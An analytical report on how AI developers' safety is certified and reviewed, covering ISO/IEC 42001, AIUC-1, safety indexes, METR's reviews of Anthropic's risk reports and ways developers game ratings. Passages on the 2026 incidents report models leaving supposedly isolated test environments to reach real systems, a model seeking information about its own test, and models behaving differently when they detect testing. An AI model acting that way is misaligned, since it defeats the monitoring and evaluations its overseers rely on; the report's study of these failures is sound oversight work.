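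AIUC-1 certification would probably miss the weakness. The auditor examines the logs of the agent that customers use, and AIUC tests the same agent by attacking it. Neither has a reason to look at experimental agents in a research sandbox.

The result would be different for a weakness in the product. If the finished coding agent obeyed instructions hidden in a file it was editing, AIUC's testers would probably find this within days, while an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might only confirm that the developer had a procedure for security testing and had followed it.

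A developer could hold all three and still leave alerts unread. A buyer concerned about this would do better to ask for last month's sandbox alerts and the time staff took to respond to each. The developer might refuse to share these records with a customer, but some outside evaluators get access to similar material when they review frontier developers' safety claims.

### A procedure or a level of safety?

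Critics of management standards object that an auditor certifies that a procedure exists, not that the result is safe. ISO/IEC 42001 is open to this objection because each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. For example, two chatbot makers might test their products against the same set of attacks, but one allows 1 in 1,000 to succeed and the other allows 1 in 20. If both measure the rate every month, investigate when it exceeds their limit and keep good records, both could earn the certificate, even though the second company's limit is 50 times as high.

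A maturity level doesn't solve this, because a company at a high level manages its work by measuring progress towards its own objectives.

Supporters reply that management standards were never meant to be sufficient on their own. In Schellman (2026), the firm's head of AI work says that AIUC-1 complements ISO/IEC 42001 by adding controls specific to agents, and that leading AI companies are adopting both. Schellman audits against both standards, so it benefits from this advice, but Zeltser independently tells buyers to check for both. Fini's *What is the AIUC-1 standard* distinguishes AIUC-1, which certifies the agent as a product, from ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the product indirectly, through the organisation that builds it. The indirect approach has the usual advantage of process evidence, which stays relevant after any one agent is replaced.

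This is a fair defence of the standard but not of the way some certifiers market it. When the accounting firm AARC-360 became a certification body in January 2026, its chief executive said the firm could help clients build AI systems that are "secure, ethical, and aligned with global best practices" (AARC-360's *AARC 360 Earns ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification Body Status* (2026)). An audit of a management system cannot establish that the AI systems built under it are secure or ethical.

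The objection mostly doesn't apply to AIUC-1, because AIUC tests what the agent does, but it still applies to the most serious harms. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the controls on society require the supplier to "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society, and advises buyers to ask what the testers did in those areas. A certified agent may therefore have been through hundreds of tests for hallucinations but have only a written policy as evidence on catastrophic misuse.

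Outcome data could settle some of this, but all three appraisals are too new to have produced much. A three-year ISO/IEC 42001 certificate issued in the autumn of 2024 doesn't expire until 2027, and AIM is only a few months old. A useful study would compare incidents at certified suppliers with incidents at similar uncertified ones, though it would have the same problems of self-selection and uneven detection as the breach data for security certificates.

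AIUC may be the best placed to show whether its tests predict losses, because an insurance claim ties a dated loss to a particular agent. If it insures only certified agents, it will have no uncertified ones to compare them with. But it could check whether the agents that did worst in its quarterly tests later produced the most claims, and publishing the result would show buyers directly how well the tests predict claims.

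## What have outside reviews of frontier developers found?

A developer decides whether to seek an AI certificate and usually chooses what it covers. It has less control over groups that grade developers from public documents, whether or not the developers cooperate. METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, has seen more than these groups because it has reviewed confidential versions of Anthropic's arguments that its models are safe. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and reached other organisations' systems. Those disclosures provide a rough check on how much the earlier reviewers had found.

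### Grades from public documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains up to June 3, mostly from public documents and news reports. The indicators range from a company's strategy for avoiding existential risks to whether it publishes its system prompts. The staff also sent each company a 35-question survey.

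Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4 and an F is 0), averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall grade (score) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
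|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

Small differences in these scores mean very little. OpenAI fell 0.02 short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute recorded this as a drop from the C+ in the previous edition. The SPICE researchers checked how far assessors agreed in software appraisals, but readers can't do the same here because the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential.

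The equal weighting of domains is another reason for caution. Information Sharing, which has ten indicators, counts as much as Existential Safety, which has four. The Information Sharing indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, neither of which helps a buyer much in assessing supplier risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got their best grades in this domain. Recalculating the scores from the letter grades without Information Sharing lowers all three companies' scores but leaves the top four companies in the same order.

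The five companies that answered the survey are also the top five. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Companies with better practices may have more to report, but the experts may also have marked companies down for lack of evidence. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the edition in which it stopped answering the survey, so some of that fall may reflect missing information.

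The institute can't verify what companies tell it or publish, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It doesn't try to assess how well developers protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Public documents can show how a developer designed a control, and occasionally that the control exists, but almost never whether it worked consistently over time. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely a given model performs in production.

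The grades are more reliable as evidence of what is missing. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had not published a full safety framework, the document in which a developer explains which dangers it looks for and what it will do about them. Outsiders can check this without anyone's cooperation, and a buyer considering one of these companies could reasonably ask why it had not published one.

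### Rating the promises

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only the frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion from its competitors would have scored only 52%.

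Fixed weights make these scores easier to reproduce than the institute's grades, because a reader can see on which criterion a company lost points. They also build SaferAI's view of good risk management into every score, so a company that handles risk well in a way the criteria don't cover would get little credit for it.

The two ratings put the same companies in nearly the same order. In July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The institute's 2026 order differs only in placing Google DeepMind above Meta. Spearman's rank correlation measures this kind of agreement, using the difference d between each company's two ranks and the number of companies n:

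ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9

Two random orderings of five companies would agree this closely only about 4% of the time. But the ratings are not independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain and SaferAI supplied some of the evidence. Both groups also read mostly the same public documents, so a company that writes a persuasive framework will do well in both. The ratings are also a year apart, and SaferAI has since updated its own.

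A company can also change the commitments in its framework. The institute's experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. A buyer who uses last year's framework score may therefore be relying on commitments the developer no longer makes.

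### What METR concluded about misalignment at Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the catastrophic risks from its own models. In it, the company judged that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. According to a security blogger's reading of the document, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's previous rating was "very low".

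Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds the argument from eight claims. The main steps are roughly these:

- The models are unlikely to be very good at causing harm covertly.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much damage.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- Severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations is harder to rule out, but the expected harm from it is low.
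- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent it.

Anthropic was less sure of the last step for hidden misalignment that affects a model generally, calling prevention only "somewhat likely". The remaining claims are that the company has considered the right threats and that the risk from someone deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

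In October, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report, which contained material that Anthropic left out of the public version. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

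METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

METR, an independent evaluator, agreed with Anthropic, but its reasons are much less reassuring than the agreement itself. It relied mostly on the step in Anthropic's argument about what the models can do, and that step gets weaker with every more capable model. If METR had relied on the safeguards, its conclusion might have carried over to the next model. METR's favourable opinion therefore applies to the models of July 2026, and a buyer has little reason to extend it to those of 2027.

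The internal version included examples, withheld from the public version, that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone grading the company from the public version would have missed this. Readers of METR's review can't examine the examples either, so they have to trust METR's judgement of them. METR at least takes no payment for its work, though developers give it access and free use of their models.

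The risk report also disclosed a failure that Anthropic had itself found. According to ai.rud.is, a gap in the classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had lasted eleven months before anyone noticed. An outside assessor who checked only that Anthropic had such classifiers would have missed the gap.

### More access, and more redactions

On November 5, METR published a second review of the August report, covering the section on AI that automates research and development. Anthropic worries about this automation because models that speed up AI research could bring dangerous capabilities before its safety measures are ready. The company sets an early warning threshold for such acceleration, which it had changed since its previous risk report.

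According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers thought much of the speed-up came from AI itself.

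In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing that it looked to her as though the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If METR's own staff can read the same evidence differently, the threshold is probably too vague for a regulator to enforce.

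The estimate of faster progress suggests that the October conclusion may not hold for as long. If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited capabilities, and those capabilities are improving twice as fast, a review will go out of date in about half the time. Yearly appraisals seemed frequent enough in 2025 but may no longer be.

More access did not lead to a fuller public account. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November review, and thezvi quotes METR acknowledging that the redactions included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions. METR did keep the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This safeguard is useful because readers can at least tell when the published evidence is incomplete.

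METR had also criticised Anthropic's earlier risk reports. For its first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had internal materials, written answers and interviews with staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. That conclusion could still be true, so a buyer needs to know whether an assessor has examined a developer's conclusion or the argument for it.

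In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, meaning how likely the tests were to reveal a dangerous tendency if the model had one. This may sound like a technical detail, but it largely determines how much a clean result is worth. If p is the chance of a dangerous tendency before testing and s is the sensitivity, the chance that remains after a clean result is

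p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Suppose there is a 10% chance, before testing, that a model has a safety problem, and that a safe model always passes. If the tests catch the problem nine times out of ten, a clean result reduces that chance to about 1%. If they catch it only half the time, the chance is still about 5%.

Nobody knows how sensitive the tests really are, partly because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts this may happen more often than its researchers can detect. A model that behaves well only when tested would pass no matter how many tests it took.

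### How deep an audit would have to go

All of these METR reviews started from a document Anthropic wrote about risks it had chosen to cover. Under Brundage and colleagues' January 2026 proposal, auditors would instead start with the whole organisation, including its internal models, security, governance and staff, and then decide which systems and claims to examine closely. They would look at misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of information and wider social harms.

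The table gives the access that each of the proposal's four AI Assurance Levels requires, and what the result can support.

| Level | Access | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months with one system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Limited confidence; honest mistakes are likely to come to light, deception much less so |
| 2 | Months of work with internal records and interviews across several departments | More confidence in how the company works in practice, though a determined company could still mislead the auditors |
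| 3 | Access deep enough for auditors to rely much less on the company's word | Confidence that the company is not hiding serious problems |
| 4 | Continuous verification | Confidence that holds even if the company is actively trying to deceive |

Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at Level 1. They recommended that level as a starting point for frontier developers in general, with Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. For those, an auditor would need, for example, a way to confirm that the records a company hands over are complete.

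METR's reviews don't fit neatly into this scale. Jurkovic and colleagues read one document and ran no tests, so their review hardly reaches Level 1, even though the document was confidential. The November investigation looks closer to Level 2 because it drew on weeks of internal data and interviews, but it addressed a narrow set of questions about the pace of research. It was not an audit of the organisation, so a buyer shouldn't treat it as evidence about other matters, such as how Anthropic protects customers' data.

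The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers themselves, describes a narrower role for outside assessors, supplementing a company's own work. They might confirm an internal result, look for weaknesses in the method, or supply expertise the company lacks, for instance in biology. The company would decide when this was worth doing.

There is a reasonable case for the narrower view, because a specialist in biological weapons can check one test well in two weeks, whereas an audit of a whole company might take months and produce a long report of doubtful accuracy. Every extra person with access to a model's weights or dangerous outputs is also a security risk. But a company that chooses what outsiders review will tend to choose problems it already knows about, and the incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026 were not among those.

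### The incidents of 2026 as a test

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems, and it later added a fourth. All four happened during tests of the models' hacking skills, in environments built by the same outside partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

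OpenAI also reported an incident in 2026 involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kumari describes OpenAI's models as having become so focused on solving a cybersecurity test that they tried to obtain information about the test itself. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, reported unsanctioned behaviour during its own testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. These failures therefore occurred in an outside assessor's testing as well as at developers, so assessors who run dangerous tests also need good containment.

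The isolation of test environments failed at Anthropic, and the monitoring that should have detected the failure did not. An appraisal with some predictive validity would have rated at least one of these controls as weak before the incidents came to light, and preferably as weaker at the affected companies than elsewhere.

The public ratings don't show a buyer which supplier is likely to have the next incident. In the December 2025 edition, Future of Life Institute (2025) criticised developers for lacking independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for action, but none of these criticisms was about isolating tests. The July 2026 edition has an indicator for monitoring and control of models used inside the company. It is part of the Existential Safety domain, where Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest grade of the nine companies, a D+. Because every company did badly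 in this domain, the grades can show that the whole industry is weak, but they can't identify the supplier most likely to have an incident.

The institute's experts advised Anthropic to treat preventing misbehaviour as seriously as detecting it. This was good advice in hindsight, although Anthropic's detection had also failed. SaferAI's criteria include containment, but they apply to what a company writes in its framework, so a company could promise excellent isolation and earn the points even if its network was misconfigured.

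METR came closer, having identified this kind of behaviour well before the July disclosures. Its June 2026 progress report listed breaking out of sandboxes among the ways in which agents exceed what their users intended, which METR (2026) called "overreach". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise that studied the risk from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a month in the spring. Knowing that agents sometimes break out of sandboxes is a good reason to check the sandboxes, but it doesn't show that a particular set of them was open to the internet.

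The fourth incident shows most clearly what a review can miss. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, and METR reviewed that model's sabotage risk in March. METR had confidential evidence for its review, but Anthropic couldn't have told METR about an incident that Anthropic hadn't noticed. METR's complaint about the sensitivity of Anthropic's tests was fair, and the incident gives some support to the broader worry that Anthropic was missing things. But the complaint was about the alignment assessment, so it hardly counts as a prediction of this incident.

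METR indirectly helped Anthropic find the fourth incident. Anthropic had first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access, but this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found that set in August while assembling material to share with METR, and it included the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further cases as serious as the four.

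This episode is probably the best evidence so far that deep access is worth the effort. Anthropic looked at its records again because an outsider was going to read them, before METR had formed any opinion. The episode also shows why an assessor should ask how a company selected the records it handed over. If METR had asked only for the transcripts Anthropic already considered relevant, it would have received the same incomplete set.

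The wider search is also limited because Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts of other Claude models. An outside assessor could have people read a random sample of the transcripts Claude cleared. If they found no problems in 1,000, that would suggest, with 95% confidence, that Claude had wrongly cleared fewer than about 3 in 1,000. Across 9.2 million transcripts, however, that could still be more than 27,000 mistakes.

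### Did the best-rated companies do worst?

Anthropic and OpenAI, which disclosed these incidents, rank first and second in the AI Safety Index. Incident counts, like breach counts, make companies that look for problems and report them seem worse, so these disclosures don't show that the ranking should be reversed. A few incidents at two companies are also far too few to estimate whether a higher grade goes with more or less risk.

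The incidents are evidence of whether anyone had examined the controls that failed. The involvement of an outside partner matters because an assessor could easily leave out a company that builds a developer's tests, just as SOC 2 reports can leave out subcontractors. Checking whether a supposedly isolated environment can reach the internet is not difficult, but the assessor has to know that the environment exists and have permission to test it. This is a good argument for Brundage and colleagues' organisation-wide scope.

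People also disagreed about what had gone wrong. According to a critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, attributing the incidents to the configuration error and not to misaligned goals. By the same account, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. An ordinary security audit should have caught the problem if the cause was only a network setting, but the alignment assessment is also at fault if the models should have realised that the systems were real and stopped. A buyer would want to know about both possible failures, but the answers currently tend to come from different assessors who see different evidence.

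Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has since paused many evaluations that give models internet access and now monitors the remaining web-search tests in real time. An assessor could check this by taking a list of test environments, including those built by partners, and trying to connect to the internet from a random sample of them every month.

Monitoring will take longer to fix. In its October filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. METR had pointed to broadly the same weakness six days earlier. A buyer could have learned of it from either document, but not from the C+ grade or the 35% score.

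## How can a developer improve its result without improving its practice?

Once buyers pay attention to a grade or certificate, a developer has a reason to work on whatever raises it. Although this work can improve safety, some of it only makes the developer look safer. Software suppliers found many ways to do this in the 1990s and 2000s, and AI developers could use most of them.

### Why effort moves to the visible work

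Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) provides the standard model, in which an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of its examples is paying teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, and one teacher in South Carolina gave students the answers.

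An AI developer is in the teacher's position when a contract depends on a certificate. Let v be its effort on a control that the assessor can see, and h its effort on one that the assessor can't. C is the total cost of this effort, and α is the reward for each unit of visible effort. In the model, a small increase in the reward changes the hidden effort at the rate

∂h/∂α = −C_vh / (C_vv C_hh − C_vh²)

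C_vh measures how much an extra unit of visible work adds to the cost of an extra unit of hidden work. C_vv and C_hh measure how quickly the cost of an extra unit of each kind of work rises as the developer does more of it. The denominator is positive, so the sign of C_vh determines whether a bigger reward raises or lowers hidden effort. If the two controls need the same engineers, C_vh is positive and hidden effort falls. If work on one control makes the other easier, C_vh is negative and hidden effort grows too.

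Suppose a safety team has 100 hours a week to divide between two controls. One is a second person's approval of every change to the system prompt, which leaves records an assessor can check. The other is reading alerts from research sandboxes, which the assessor doesn't see because the sandboxes are outside the certificate's scope. Each control prevents harm worth $100,000 a year times the square root of the weekly hours spent on it, so the first few hours on each prevent the most harm. An even split prevents about $707,000 of harm a year through each control, or $1.41 million in total.

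If the team moves 40 hours from alerts to approvals before an appraisal, approvals prevent $949,000 of harm and alerts only $316,000, for a total of $1.26 million. Without anyone lying, the assessor correctly finds that approvals have improved by a third, even though the developer's overall protection has fallen by a tenth.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a more extreme case, in which the worker's hours are interchangeable and the hidden work earns nothing. Any reward for the visible work, however small, then leads the worker to put all their effort into it. The developer might hire more staff to win the certificate, but if the whole team worked on approvals, it would need 200 hours a week just to get back to $1.41 million. A partial shift is more likely because an incident would cost a real developer money, which gives it a reason of its own to read alerts.

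Their solution is to weaken the reward for the visible work when the hidden work is important and hard to measure. This is a reason for buyers not to let one certificate decide a large contract. They also suggest giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could likewise have a separate team read the alerts, although its managers could still cut that team's budget to pay for the certificate.

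### How software suppliers raised their ratings

For *Bursting the CMM Hype* (2004), Koch interviewed appraisers, suppliers and buyers about ratings under the Capability Maturity Model (CMM). One common trick was to get part of a company appraised and advertise the level for all of it. Appraisal teams usually looked at 10% to 30% of a supplier's projects, but every services company Koch interviewed claimed its rating applied company-wide. Four advertised an "enterprise" Level 5 without saying where the appraisals took place or how many projects they covered.

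The suppliers argued that Level 3 and above require a common process across the company, so if the sampled projects follow it well, the others should too. In *CMMI*, a briefing for defence officials, Baldwin illustrated the flaw in this argument with a company whose Division A had earned the rating while the buyer's project was in another division.

A supplier could also keep a rating after its practice had lapsed. Schaeffer warned in 2005 that organisations tended to let their practice erode once they had the level they wanted. Growth could have the same effect without any bad intent. Some of the Indian suppliers in Koch's article were adding 50 to 60 developers a week, none of whom had worked there when the supplier was appraised. Temin, in *Maintain control*, advised government buyers to ask whether the developers behind a rating still worked for the supplier and would work on their project.

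Preparation was easiest under the original 1987 questionnaire. Jesse Martak, who had led a development group in Westinghouse's defence business, told Koch it was "easy to cram for the test". Later appraisals relied more on interviews, so some managers rehearsed their staff. One lead appraiser, David Constant, found that a company had coached all its developers on what to say. He stopped the interviews and began naming each interviewee just before the session. He thought the company was good enough to earn its level without coaching.

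Some suppliers looked for an appraiser who would give them the rating they wanted. In the early 1990s, an executive whose company was plainly at Level 1 asked two lead appraisers, "How much for a Level 2?" One walked out, but the other stayed and the company got its rating. Another appraiser told Koch that some Chinese consultancies promised clients a level in advance and then expected him to award it.

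Others claimed a level without being appraised. In 2003, a Chicago company hired an offshore supplier that claimed to be at Level 4 but had never had an appraisal. Such a lie was fairly unlikely to be caught at the time because the Software Engineering Institute kept appraisal results confidential. The head of one Indian supplier said that fewer than 10% of customers asked for proof.

Suppliers could also weaken the report of a sound appraisal. One appraiser complained that companies asked her to condense detailed findings into shallow slides that could "gloss over important details". Schaeffer and colleagues found that some organisations at the top levels, where a supplier has to manage some of its work statistically, had picked a single subprocess to measure. If that subprocess had little to do with the company's goals, the higher level might not benefit a customer.

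Much of this comes from appraisers, some of them anonymous, talking about their competitors. It is good evidence that each trick existed but poor evidence of how common any of them was. The institute acknowledged only one recent case of revoking an appraiser's licence for wrongly awarding a level, but it didn't monitor suppliers' claims.

### The Defense Department's complaints

Defence officials and their advisers compiled several lists of problems with CMMI, the CMM's successor, between 2005 and 2007. The table matches the main complaints with the changes in version 1.2, as described in *Achieving the Vision* (Schaeffer, 2006), in *Resolving CMMI Issues* (Richter, 2006), and by Schaeffer and colleagues.

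| Complaint | Response in or alongside version 1.2 | What the response left open |
|---|---|---|
| A level lasted for life, though people and processes changed | Ratings expire after three years | Practice could slip within the three years |
| Samples were small, and suppliers influenced the choice of projects | New sampling rules; the lead appraiser certifies that the sample is representative, and the supplier discloses which projects it left out and why | Most projects could still go unexamined |
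| Buyers couldn't tell which unit had earned a level | The disclosure statement names the units and projects | Buyers had to read it |
| New projects started without the rated processes | A new goal and two new practices on using company processes from the start of a project | An appraiser might not check until years after the contract award |
| Appraisers varied in quality and independence | Integrity training, audits by the institute, and lead appraisers from outside the rated business unit | The supplier still chose and paid the appraiser |
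| Nobody agreed what Levels 4 and 5 meant | Oral exams for appraisers at those levels, who must certify that the measured processes serve the company's goals | A shared definition was not due until October 2007 |
| Buyers misunderstood and misused levels | A guidebook for buyers | Whether to use levels to choose suppliers at all |

Most of these reforms made misleading claims easier to detect but did not make a level harder to earn. Easier detection helps only buyers who check, and few of Koch's buyers did.

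The top complaint on both 2006 lists was that programmes ran at lower maturity levels than their companies advertised. Richter listed only one response, that the Defense Contract Management Agency had begun collecting data. Schaeffer also counted the expiry date and the better disclosure statements, but these address the problem indirectly.

The agency's first results covered 30 programmes. On 77% of them, suppliers followed their own processes with only minor lapses, which casts some doubt on the suspicion that suppliers were mostly cheating. Schedule pressure was the main reason they departed from their processes. Maturity levels did not correlate with performance on cost or schedule.

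All 30 suppliers claimed at least Level 3, so the data can't show whether they performed better than suppliers with lower ratings. But if most of them were following their processes and those at higher levels still performed no better, gaming can explain only part of the problem. This fits the Tri-Service finding that a team can faithfully follow the wrong processes.

### Certified without adopting the standard

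Researchers have studied decoupling most directly among companies certified to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. *Decoupling of a management standard* examined how managers at 21 certified organisations informally reinterpreted some requirements and modified others to get the certificate without following all of the standard's rules. The study can show how decoupling happens, but 21 cases are too few to estimate how common it is.

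Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, found that ISO-certified companies in China chose how far to comply according to what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties they expected the customers to impose. Two companies with the same certificate could therefore behave differently. Demanding customers may also have chosen better suppliers in the first place, so monitoring probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

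Picking a supplier with a reputable certifier helps less than a buyer might hope. *Does the selection of ISO 14001 registrars matter* looked at 106 facilities in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou with environmental management certificates. The certifier's reputation was only weakly linked to how well a facility's environmental policy met the standard. A policy statement is about the easiest thing for an auditor to check, so the link with daily practice may be weaker still.

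ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, relies on the same kind of audit as the older standards. Some AI developers certified to it may well not follow it in practice, but this is an inference from the older standards.

### Documented routes among AI developers

Narrowing an appraisal's scope is the easiest method to document, because it is usually done openly and within the rules. AI suppliers choose which services an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers and which agent to submit for AIUC-1. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives another example. Anthropic's May 2025 safety policy, since replaced, promised outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". These examples don't show that a developer has used a narrow scope to hide a known weakness, which would be much harder for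 an outsider to establish.

Developers can also write policies to match a rating's indicators. SaferAI publishes its criteria and specific suggestions for each company. A company that copied its competitors' best provisions into its own framework would score about three times the median, even if it changed nothing else. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for reputation.

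The closest documented case is G42, an AI company that SaferAI helped to write its framework. SaferAI later scored that framework at 24%, third among the 12 it rated and ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. SaferAI disclosed its involvement, and advice from risk specialists may well have improved how G42 works. But a reader can't tell from the score whether G42 acted on the advice or only adopted its wording.

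The best-documented method is to reword a safety framework so that its commitments are easier to meet. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every retrievable public version of 12 developers' frameworks and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. In 75% of material changes to a commitment, the developer had weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress relative to 2020–2024 rates. It dropped the number and the dates in the new version, while describing the capability levels as "sharpened" in the announcement.

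The 75% figure excludes the 173 new commitments. If all of those counted as improvements, weakening would make up just under half of all changes. The pattern also varied, and in the latest revisions from Meta and Google DeepMind, most changes to existing commitments made them stronger.

Readers who relied on the developers' own explanations would have missed much of this. Of 392 material changes that came with some explanation, developers did not identify 118, and for another 134 they named the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. Together these make up 64% of the changes. Developers were more likely to leave out a weakening than a strengthening (70% against 52%). Nine times, a developer replaced a file without changing its address or version label, so two readers could hold different documents with the same name.

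Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and suggests that the people who write change logs may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures. No other person coded the changes independently. Zhu used language models for the first pass and for the checks, and their codes often differed from Zhu's on whether a developer had fully announced a change or only hinted at it. Their codes matched Zhu's much more closely on whether a change strengthened or weakened a commitment, so the finding that most changes weaken a commitment is more reliable than the 64% figure.

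xAI's case is more pointed. Its draft framework included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without them. xAI gave no account of what it had changed. The sequence is a matter of record, but whether xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4 is conjecture.

Weakening its framework improves a developer's result only in some appraisals. An auditor who checks the developer against its current promises will apply the weaker ones, so the developer passes more easily. But changing "will" to "may consider" should lower the developer's SaferAI score at the next update, because SaferAI gives fewer points for the weaker wording. A buyer who sees a clean compliance review and a falling framework score should look at what the developer stopped promising.

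### Routes that rest on conjecture

A developer could improve its result by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Suppose it commissions the same 900-prompt attack test on five versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%. The average result would be nine failures, but the luckiest version would have only five or six. If the developer publishes only that report, the model will appear to fail about a third less often than it really does. An assessor could remove this bias by repeating the test on the chosen version, and could learn about the other four by asking how many versions the developer had tested.

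A company that chooses its own review period could also end it just before a major launch, so that the sample contains no approvals from the weeks when staff were busiest. Buyers can look for gaps between the periods covered by successive reports, or for a release that falls outside all of those periods.

Managers might also limit what staff can tell an assessor. They could sit in on interviews, route every question through lawyers or leave an engineer who raised a concern off the interview list. A company with valuable secrets and dangerous models has legitimate reasons for confidentiality, so abuse is hard to recognise from outside. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 frameworks commits the company to letting outside evaluators publish without suppression. Evaluators therefore lack that protection, but the finding doesn't show that anyone has silenced an assessor.

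Finally, models can behave differently when they detect a test, so a good result may not carry over to ordinary use.

### When preparing for an assessor helps

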